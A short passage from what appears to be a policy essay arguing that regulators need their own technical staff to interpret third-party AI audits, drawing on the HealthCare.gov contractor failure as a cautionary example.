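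HealthCare.gov shows the risk of a government office depending on contractors it can't supervise. GAO found in 2014 that the responsible agency had started the project without effective planning or oversight. The site failed at launch, and the cost of building the federal insurance marketplace rose from $56 million to more than $209 million in about two and a half years.

The same applies to audits that companies commission. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) points out that an audit only produces information, which someone else has to understand and act on. Even Scale, which wants to build many more tests for the government, accepts that the government "has to be the one to make the analysis." If METR reported that a model was dangerous and Accenture reported that the company's safeguards were adequate, a regulator would need its own staff to read the test records, rerun the tests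 and decide which report to believe.
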